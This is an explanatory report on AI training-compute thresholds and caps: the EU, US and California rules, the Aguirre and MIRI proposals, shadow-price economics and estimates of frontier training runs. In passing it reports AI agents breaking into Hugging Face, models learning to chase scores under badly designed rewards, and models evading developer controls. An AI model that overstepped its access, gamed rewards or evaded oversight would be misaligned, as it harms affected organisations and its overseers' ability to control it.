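# Do training-compute thresholds set well above current use constrain AI development?

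## Training-compute thresholds, caps and what it means for one to bind

A training-compute threshold is a limit, set in a law or a proposal, on the amount of calculation used to train an AI model. Governments have set such thresholds since 2023, and companies and campaigners have proposed others, some far above what any developer was using at the time. A threshold that high probably doesn't slow anyone down at first, because no one is close to it. It could constrain developers within a few years if training compute grows fast enough, or sooner if companies decide against building computing capacity that they could not legally use in full. It may also never constrain them, because cost or other obstacles may keep training runs below it. To judge which of these is likely, we first need to know what the threshold counts.

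### What the lines count

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second, so one running for a week does about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

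For a language model there is a shortcut that needs no knowledge of the hardware:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments of its training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Processing a token takes roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or about four more. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the calculation should count only those active parameters.

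Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At peak speed, that is about 127,000 chip-weeks on A100s, or 10,000 chips running for three months. Real clusters do not sustain peak speed, so training would take longer. The formula leaves out some operations and can be off by a noticeable percentage, but most legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, so the error rarely changes which side of a threshold a model falls on.

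A bigger source of confusion is which stages of training to count. Developers start with pre-training, a long run on a huge body of text, then adjust the model with smaller runs (fine-tuning, reinforcement learning). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that no agreed standard exists and that most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run. Heim and Koessler want regulators to do the same, arguing that fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of. The EU counts all compute used to improve the model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic training data. If a model uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training and another 14% in later stages, the total is 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP. That exceeds the EU threshold, but the model would fall below it if only pre-training counted. Heim and Koessler's percentages date from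 2024, and the choice of method matters more for any developer that has since shifted effort into the later stages.

### Triggers and caps

Trigger thresholds attach duties to training runs that exceed them but leave those runs legal, while caps forbid such runs. In public debate, people often call both "compute limits", although only caps literally limit compute.

Every training-compute threshold so far in US or EU law triggers duties rather than capping compute. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on entering office, set its threshold at 10^26 operations. Companies training a model above it had to notify the government, report how they protected the model from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The order used the same figure for a separate duty on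 cloud providers with foreign customers (Federal Register, 2023).

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold. Under the consolidated version on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to carry systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also decide to place a model in this class whatever its training compute. A developer who stops at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP therefore cannot be sure of avoiding these duties, and so has less reason to stop there. Recital 111 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, also calls for the threshold to be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve.

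California's SB 53 returned to the 10^26 threshold and counts fine-tuning towards it, as a reader noted beneath a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 have followed California's law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Their requirements are deliberately not very onerous. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier-AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

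Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, proposed a federal threshold in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that would cover a developer only if its models need more than 10^25 FLOP to train and it either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A start-up below both financial thresholds would not be covered, even if it exceeded the compute threshold. By October 2026 the company's representatives were pitching a draft bill on this basis to members of Congress, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

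Caps on training compute have only been proposed. The highest prominent one comes from Anthony Aguirre, in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He proposes a hard limit of 10^27 FLOP and a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on running a model, and acknowledges in a footnote that 10^27 was more than any system trained up to then had used. The 10^27 limit applies to all the computation behind a model's output, though it is often described as a limit on a training run. According to the essay's appendixes, this includes data preparation, fine-tuning and, where a small model learns from the output of a larger one, the training of the larger one. Aguirre intends the cap to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on strict liability and licensing for the powerful systems that could still be built under it.

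MIRI's own proposal, by contrast, sets its cap below current practice. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They note that DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that much compute and gpt-oss-120B about five times. The draft agreement also has a trigger at 10^22 FLOP. Before a run above that level, a developer must hand over its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run in writing. If either side refuses, the trigger acts as a cap of 10^22 FLOP for that developer.

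| Line | Date | Level | Kind | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 2023 | 10^26 operations | Trigger | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 2024 | 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Trigger | Law |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | 10^26 FLOP, with fine-tuning | Trigger | Law |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 2025 | 10^27 FLOP and 10^20 FLOP/s | Cap, with registration from 10^25 | Proposal |
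| MIRI draft agreement | 2025 | 10^24 FLOP | Cap, with a trigger at 10^22 | Proposal |
| Anthropic's framework | 2026 | 10^25 FLOP, plus a revenue or spending test | Trigger | Proposal |

Aguirre's number is unusually high among proposals for an international limit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists treaty proposals with thresholds of 10^21, 10^23, 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, all at least a hundred times lower than his.

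These thresholds and caps all use compute mainly because regulators have no better measure available in time. MIRI's researchers would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can establish that until a model exists, and they fear that by then it may be too late. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins and count it as the run proceeds. Heim and Koessler add that outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small firms. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the makers of systemic-risk models as "a handful of companies".

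Compute is nevertheless a crude proxy for danger. Heim and Koessler defend it only as a trigger, a first filter that selects models for closer testing, and they argue that it should generally not determine by itself what a developer must finally do. Under a cap, compute alone does determine that. MIRI responds that testing comes after the dangerous step and that nobody knows how much compute that step requires, so the sensible course is to stop early. One can therefore accept Heim and Koessler's whole case for compute as a measure and still reject every cap in the table.

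### Headroom, slack and the shadow price

Below, "ceiling" means any of these lines treated simply as a fixed upper level. Its headroom is the ceiling divided by the largest amount of compute anyone uses. The imaginary road has a headroom of 3. If the model in the worked example, at 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, were the largest in the world, the headroom would be about 42 for Aguirre's cap and about 4 for California's line. It would be 0.4 for the European line, meaning that developers had already passed it.

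Headroom describes usage and is silent on the reasons for it. A ceiling binds if developers would act differently without it, and it is slack if they stay below it for other reasons, such as the price of chips. Economists have a standard way of writing this down. Let C be training compute, V(C) the value of a model of that size to its developer, cost(C) the expense of training it, and K the cap. The developer's problem is to

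maximise V(C) − cost(C), subject to C ≤ K.

C* is the amount of training compute the developer would use without a cap. If C* is below the cap K, the developer trains at C* and a slightly higher cap wouldn't change that, so the shadow price (the gain from raising the cap by one FLOP) is zero. If C* is above K, the developer stops at K, and the shadow price is the value of one more FLOP minus its cost.

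Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of compute adds the same value, that each FLOP costs a fixed price p, and that the developer's preferred run is the 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of the example. The shadow price is zero under a cap of 10^26, 10^27 or 10^30 FLOP, so the choice among them makes no difference to this developer. Under a cap of 10^25, the next FLOP would be worth 2.4p and cost p. The shadow price is therefore 1.4p, which is the most the developer would pay for permission to use one more FLOP, on top of the price of the computing itself.

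A developer can cross a trigger by accepting the duties that come with it, so it compares the cost of those duties, F, with the loss from keeping its run at the line. With the same invented numbers and a trigger at 10^25, staying at the line would cost the developer about 29% of the full run's compute bill, so it will cross unless F is larger than that. A developer whose preferred run is only just over the line loses almost nothing by trimming the last few per cent, so even light paperwork can be enough to keep it below the line. This is why economists who study thresholds look for bunching, an unusual number of cases just below the line. Where the duties repeat what a company does anyway, F is close to zero and the trigger changes nothing, even for developers far above it.

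The match between "slack" and "zero shadow price" depends on an assumption about V, that each further FLOP is worth less than the one before, which may not always hold for AI training. Suppose the only run much more profitable than today's is one at 10^28 FLOP, because some commercially decisive ability appears only at that scale. A cap of 10^27 FLOP would rule out that run, and the developer would fall back to 2.4 × 10^25. Headroom would be 42, and a slightly higher cap would be worth nothing, yet the cap would bind in the sense that the developer would act differently without it. Nobody has shown that returns to compute have this shape, but low usage under a high cap does not by itself rule it out.

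The model also covers a single period under certainty. The developer chooses one run, knowing its value, its cost and the level of the cap. Under these assumptions, if V is smooth, a cap above the preferred run has no effect. Real developers order chips and build data centres years before the runs that will use them, without knowing how large those runs should be or whether the rule will still exist. A cap that has no influence on this year's run can still lower the expected return on a data centre meant for a run three years away. Evidence from outside the one-period model is needed to tell whether that reduction is large enough to change anyone's plans.

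## Four views of what a high ceiling does

People tend to draw four conclusions about a ceiling far above current use: that it does nothing, that it rightly leaves most developers alone, that it will restrain them later, and that it limits the wrong quantity. These are partly predictions about developers and partly opinions about what a rule is for, so one person can hold two or three of them at once, as several of the people below do.

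### A limit that changes nothing

If no developer wants to train above a ceiling, repealing it would not change any training run. The political danger, on this view, is that a government can say it has limited AI without requiring anything of companies, which gives legislators less reason to pass a stricter rule. CSIS's finding that only modest state bills became law gives this view some support.

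Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has made the narrower complaint that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He added that relying on this threshold had already left one serious event outside regulation, the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face.

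The argument appears more often in criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord covers internal controls and audits and doesn't limit compute, but critics make the same objection, that no company had to do anything differently. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks, made this case in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. By law, the agreements that CFIUS negotiates must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, the companies say that they "will" meet regularly to set standards, but only that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt four layers of controls, and nobody could ever show that a company had broken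 a promise worded that way. The official's larger objection was that the companies' commercial reasons to keep testing frontier capabilities did not change.

AI Central, an opinion newsletter, claims that all six signatories already had the controls in place, though it does not document this company by company. It also argues that the commitment could come to constrain other companies, because the signatories wrote that the measures may one day belong in law. If Congress agreed, the rule would still not constrain the signatories, but rivals without safety teams and outside auditors would have to pay for them from scratch.

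A weak rule does more damage if it replaces a strong one. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) raised this worry about Anthropic's draft federal bill. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, so large-scale fraud would not count. CNA reported that the bill would override some state laws, including California's. The bill's threshold is based on harm rather than compute, but a federal compute threshold with light duties could displace state law in the same way.

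Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that Congress should override state law on AI safety only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He promised to reword the draft so that states kept a clearer role, for instance in setting standards for independent evaluators. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this reply and objects that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

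If the critics are right about displacement, a ceiling set well above current use changes what legislators do, even though it does not constrain developers.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised Trump on AI, has a different reason to think outside limits add little. In a post of 13 September 2026, which Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) reproduces, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier and can slow down whenever they like. He thinks fear of product liability and customers' preference for predictable models already push them to do so. On this view, a limit would not constrain companies because they would already be holding back for their own reasons. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Mother Jones quotes, expects instead that companies will probably not change much without intervention that changes their incentives.

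### A filter for a few large models

Supporters of trigger thresholds could accept much of this description without taking it as criticism, because they never wanted the threshold to change the size of training runs. The Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends thresholds as a way to identify models for closer scrutiny, as do Heim and Koessler.

One argument for filtering models by size before anyone has tested them is that abilities can appear abruptly. The institute's article gives the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, whose early versions could barely do arithmetic until performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying improvement is smooth. The article responds that all-or-nothing results are often the ones that matter, since an answer to a mathematics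 problem is either right or wrong. A regulator who cannot predict which ability will come next can still require a closer look at every model large enough to have a new one.

The other part of this view is that the filter spares small firms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted only five to ten US firms that make frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended California's SB 53 on this ground, saying that its drafters wrote it to affect only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Decoder, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*). His co-founder Jack Clark argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", and compared the law's disclosure duties to labels on food and medicine (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses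 Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

By this standard, a trigger with a lot of headroom has failed, or at least come too early, because there are no models above it to examine. A filter works when its headroom is below 1 and a few models are above it.

The threshold also needs adjusting. The institute's article cites research in which better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about two and a half years, and a fixed threshold would miss models as capable as ones it catches today. That is a reason to lower it. But computing also gets cheaper, which brings smaller firms up to the threshold and is a reason to raise it. The article recommends a mechanism for updating the threshold but leaves open whether to raise or lower it.

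### Sacks and Anthropic on the 10^25 line

Sacks and Anthropic disagree about this. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "regulatory capture", meaning the use of regulation to shut out competitors, and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. On 17 October 2026 he asked in a post whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes part of the post. He wrote that some of the ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

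On 30 November, after Amodei had again appealed for federal legislation, Sacks said that the proposed threshold is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Rules written for advanced AI would therefore reach developers of much less capable systems. Large laboratories can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, so the rules would favour the companies already in the lead.

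Anthropic's answer is the financial test in its framework, which exempts smaller developers even if their models exceed 10^25 FLOP. Cimino described the draft bill as a translation of that framework into legislative language. If the bill includes the financial test, it exempts most start-ups however large their models are. According to IT之家, McCandlish added on 4 December that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most other developers. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so more of its models would fall between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but he acknowledges that he cannot see the rivals' figures.

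The financial test addresses Sacks's point about costs for small firms today, but it deals less well with his word "eventually". Because the test's amounts are in dollars and the AI business is growing quickly, a company that still looks small beside OpenAI in a few years might reach the revenue limit of $500 million a year. Sacks's factor of 100 seems weaker. McCandlish says that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than ten times the proposed threshold. Sacks could still be right about the largest models, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

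The two sides also measure the threshold against different things, so "too low" and "unchanged" can both be fair descriptions of the same number. The US government first used 10^26 in October 2023, and Anthropic began to recommend 10^25 in June 2026, thirty-two months later. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every nine months, it rose about twelvefold in that time, and a model trained with 10^25 in 2026 could do roughly what a model trained with 10^26 could do in 2023. Sacks compares the threshold with the largest training runs, and by that measure it has fallen well behind. The nine-month figure is an old estimate, and the match between the two thresholds is only approximate.

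### A cap that restrains later

The case for agreeing on a cap before it binds depends on training compute continuing to grow. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that the compute used for notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that pace, training runs would reach a cap set at ten times current use in about a year and a half. According to the article, however, that pace is unlikely to continue because of the cost of training and the limited supply of chips.

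Agreeing early is attractive because nobody has to give anything up. In 2025, governments could have signed up to Aguirre's proposed cap without ordering a company to delete a model or shut a data centre. They would also have had time to build the institutions. Registration would start a hundred times below the cap, so officials would have practice in checking large runs before any run came near the limit. In CFIUS's terms, the cap would not yet be effective, but it could already be verifiable and monitorable.

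Other supporters of international limits want them to bind much sooner. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk from superintelligence very small will take many years of slowdown. The US is not that many years ahead of China, so it probably cannot slow down for long enough without an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then negotiate. The cap in MIRI's draft agreement would also bind on its first day.

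Lifland's reasons therefore support a cap with headroom only if such a cap is easier to obtain and still takes effect in time. It might be easier to obtain, because some people who think a pause is infeasible may well prefer a late limit to none. Amodei, in a passage that Lifland quotes, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and someone could agree with him only that it is infeasible. But Sacks, in his September post, thought China very unlikely to join any global agreement, and if he is right, headroom doesn't help.

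Companies could also set their own limits in advance. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judged a simple version of this proposal good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

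### The wrong quantity

A cap on training compute restrains AI only to the extent that more capable models need more compute. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, questioned whether they do in her 2024 paper *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly, and that the thresholds governments were then designing would probably fail to reduce risk.

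McCandlish made a similar argument in 2026, drawing on knowledge of his own company's models. According to IT之家, he said that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than outsiders expect and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. He expects AI systems to take over more of the research on algorithms, which could make capability rise faster even if training runs hardly grow. A cap on the size of a run would do little to prevent that. McCandlish still regards compute as an important basis of AI research, but wants regulators to also consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

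A METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus made a related point in a personal capacity. They wrote that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently rather than using more of it (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). METR is an organisation that evaluates AI models.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), responds to Pachocki by examining pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for three OpenAI models. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876,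 but scored 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o1. Kaplan also warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or behave in other unwanted ways.

These figures count heavily against a rule that covers only pretraining, but less against one that covers all training compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. Aguirre's cap and the EU's threshold both include that compute. Pretraining also still matters. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that almost all of its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training, but that pretraining has been improving again since GPT-5.3.

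McCandlish's claim is harder for supporters of a cap to answer, because his totals include the later stages. backslashN (2026) points this out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, and sees it as bad news for Plan A, one of the international deals that Lifland mentions. The designers of Plan A reasoned that companies could safely publish better algorithms, since inspectors would be watching every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, smaller clusters that nobody watches may soon be large enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that McCandlish had said "most" of the year's Claude models, so the very largest may have used more. That is a fair correction, but the problem remains, because some of the models under 10^26 were at the frontier when Anthropic released them.

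### Where the views fit together and where they conflict

Some of this disagreement is about purpose, so no measurement will settle it. Someone who wants oversight of a few large models and someone who wants a slower race can agree that a 10^26 FLOP trigger leaves every training run unchanged, but only the first will be satisfied with that. Aguirre's law could serve both, because it would require registration at one level and impose a cap at another. People who doubt compute as a measure can also still support compute thresholds, as McCandlish does with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

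The hope that a high cap will restrain developers later is harder to reconcile with the claim that progress comes mainly from better methods. If developers can keep improving their models without larger training runs, they may never reach the cap. They may also reach it, stop making their runs larger, and keep improving their models. The cap would then limit the size of runs without achieving what its supporters wanted.

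Four questions of fact separate the views:

1. How much compute do the largest training runs use now? Companies usually keep this secret. Without it, nobody can say how much headroom a cap has, or whether a trigger has any models above it.
2. How soon will usage reach the line, and will the line still be there? A cap agreed early is worth little if growth stalls below it, or if governments raise it as soon as it starts to hurt.
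3. Do developers react in advance? If they do, the cap is already doing something, whatever its headroom.
4. How much can developers achieve below the line? If the answer is nearly everything they want, even a cap that every large developer has reached will not slow AI by much.

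## How large training runs are today, and which ceilings lie above them

The largest training runs have passed the European and Californian thresholds. Of the limits described so far, only Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP may still be above them, probably by no more than a factor of two. But many of the best models are much smaller than the largest ones, and most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 apparently fall below California's threshold. All these comparisons rely on outside estimates and a few short company statements.

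### Estimating a run from outside

One way to estimate a training run's compute is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the run and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips sustain. For example, 20,000 A100s working at 40% of peak speed for three months do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the usual estimate for GPT-4. The other way is to use the formula from the first section, 6 × parameters × training tokens.

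Where a company publishes enough, we can check the two methods against each other. Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta used about 16,000 H100 chips, each capable of roughly 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about ten weeks, which is plausible.

Developers of closed models rarely publish these numbers, so outsiders work from hints. Willison (2025) reproduced a note by Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, reporting that Anthropic had told him Claude Sonnet 3.7 cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. If that means $40 million, at $4 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If it means $80 million, at $2 per H100-hour and 50% utilisation, with 8-bit arithmetic that doubles the chip's speed, the total is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.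 Both estimates are reasonable, but they differ by a factor of 13. The lower one barely exceeds the European threshold, while the higher one exceeds California's. Anthropic also told Mollick that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model, which puts it below California's threshold.

Outside estimates of training compute have smaller errors when the size of the cluster is public, but they are still uncertain. Estimates for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra have ranged from about 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. An error of that size matters mainly for models near a threshold.

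### The largest models are often not the best

The research institute Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute for hundreds of models, a project described in its *Tracking large-scale AI models*. It estimates that GPT-4, from 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Its estimates for two 2025 models from Elon Musk's company xAI are about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4.

According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. In every previous generation, the newer model had used more.

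Epoch's explanation is that, around September 2024, developers found better ways to train models to reason after pre-training. Until then, most language models had used about a hundred times as much compute in pre-training as in later training. The new methods let developers cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and still get the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could now match the result with $20 million and $2 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold reduction is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

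That explains why OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 and get something better still. Epoch thinks OpenAI ran out of time. Scaling up the new methods needed many experiments and a lot of good data, both of which take longer for a large model. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI pushed the new methods as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. Epoch expected the drop in compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5 did.

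This is an outside inference, since OpenAI has published neither total. OpenAI's later data on log-perplexity give it some support. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the company's newest models below 0.8. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing that most of that improvement is recent and that GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4. If OpenAI had put far more compute into pre-training GPT-5 and its first successors, their scores should have improved more. This evidence is indirect, though. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens during the period, and the test set is small.

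GPT-5 was also less unusual than it looked. Epoch estimated that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or under about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth exceeded that level without clearly outperforming the best rival models. Judging by the largest run in 2025 would therefore overestimate the compute behind most of the leading models by a factor of about eight or more.

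Estimates for the largest 2026 models are higher but less certain. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, puts the largest model of that year at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Its author guesses that this is probably Anthropic's Mythos 5 and possibly OpenAI's GPT-5.5 too. The guess about GPT-5.5 fits poorly with the perplexity data, on which GPT-5.5 scores about the same as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 used slightly less training compute than Grok 4, so a GPT-5.5 run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP would have been more than twice as large as GPT-4.5's. OpenAI would also have had another year or so to improve its methods, so one would expect GPT-5.5 to have a visibly lower perplexity score.

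Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* is more sceptical about runs of this size. It says xAI is the only company that anyone suggests may have completed a 10^27 FLOP run, and that other estimates put that run closer to 10^26. For the other companies, such a run would have occupied their chips for months and forced them to split the work among several data centres, which is less efficient.

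### What Anthropic has disclosed

According to IT之家, McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26 FLOP. His statement is better evidence than any of these estimates because he can see Anthropic's records. He added that some models used considerably less and that outsiders generally overestimate the compute Anthropic needs to train Claude. Kaplan repeated the claim the same day. McCandlish accepted that publishing it would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against its competitors, but he thought the matter had become too important to keep secret.

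Anthropic has an interest in making this statement because it supports the lower threshold the company wants. But that threshold would also bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and the statement fits what Epoch had found about leading models a year earlier. It is more surprising given that Anthropic told Mollick in 2025 that future models would be much bigger than Sonnet 3.7.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no counting method. Headroom depends only on the largest model, so Nesov's point about the word "most" matters for it too.

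Outsiders also can't check it yet. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and other sensitive internal data for a study of how fast the company's research was moving. Anthropic redacted much of METR's report before publication. McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A similar review of training compute could settle the question without making any compute totals public.

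EconoTimes gives no source for Sacks's figure of roughly 10^27 FLOP for leading models. If Mythos 5 did use 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and most other Claude models used less than 10^26, Sacks and McCandlish are both right about the models they have in mind.

### How the counting rule moves the answer

Epoch AI counts the compute used for pre-training and for post-training, which is everything done to the model afterwards, including reinforcement learning. It leaves out the compute used to produce synthetic data. In a joint article, Epoch and writers from Google DeepMind describe an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, for which generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The EU includes synthetic data compute in its total, but Biden's executive order did not.

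Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", makes a bigger difference. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. According to the article, current policies typically count only the compute from the student's training run, while Aguirre would also count the teacher's.

To see how much this can change one model's compute total, suppose a student model used 7 × 10^25 FLOP in pre-training. Reinforcement learning adds 30% to that, synthetic data adds another 25%, and the teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

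| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 7.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning, as Epoch counts | 9.1 × 10^25 | No |
| The same plus synthetic data, as the EU counts | 1.09 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The same plus the teacher's training, as Aguirre counts | 6.1 × 10^26 | Yes |

The percentages are invented, but they are within the range that Epoch describes. Reinforcement learning is becoming a larger share of total training compute. It probably used less than 10% as much compute as pre-training for OpenAI's o1 and about 20% as much for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, and Epoch thought in 2025 that it could soon make up most of the compute behind frontier models. Reinforcement learning compute is harder to estimate from outside than pre-training compute, because much of it goes to generating attempts at problems, and developers don't say how many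 they generate. A separate reward model often scores those attempts, and the current rules omit the compute used to build it.

Another problem is that developers often release several models built on one expensive pre-training run, and outsiders have to guess which models share a run. The blog post *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* tries to work this out by asking models multiple-choice questions about events on particular days and finding the date after which they start to fail. The post speculates that every Claude model from Opus 4.7 onwards comes from a single run with data up to late December 2025.

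If that run was the 1.3 × 10^27 one, any rule that counts the compute of the run a model was built on would put all of those models far above 10^26. McCandlish's claim could then be true only if he counted just the additional training each model received, which would make the claim much less interesting. The simpler explanation for the shared date is shared data. Anthropic could have trained several models of different sizes on text collected up to the same month, and the quiz results would have been the same.

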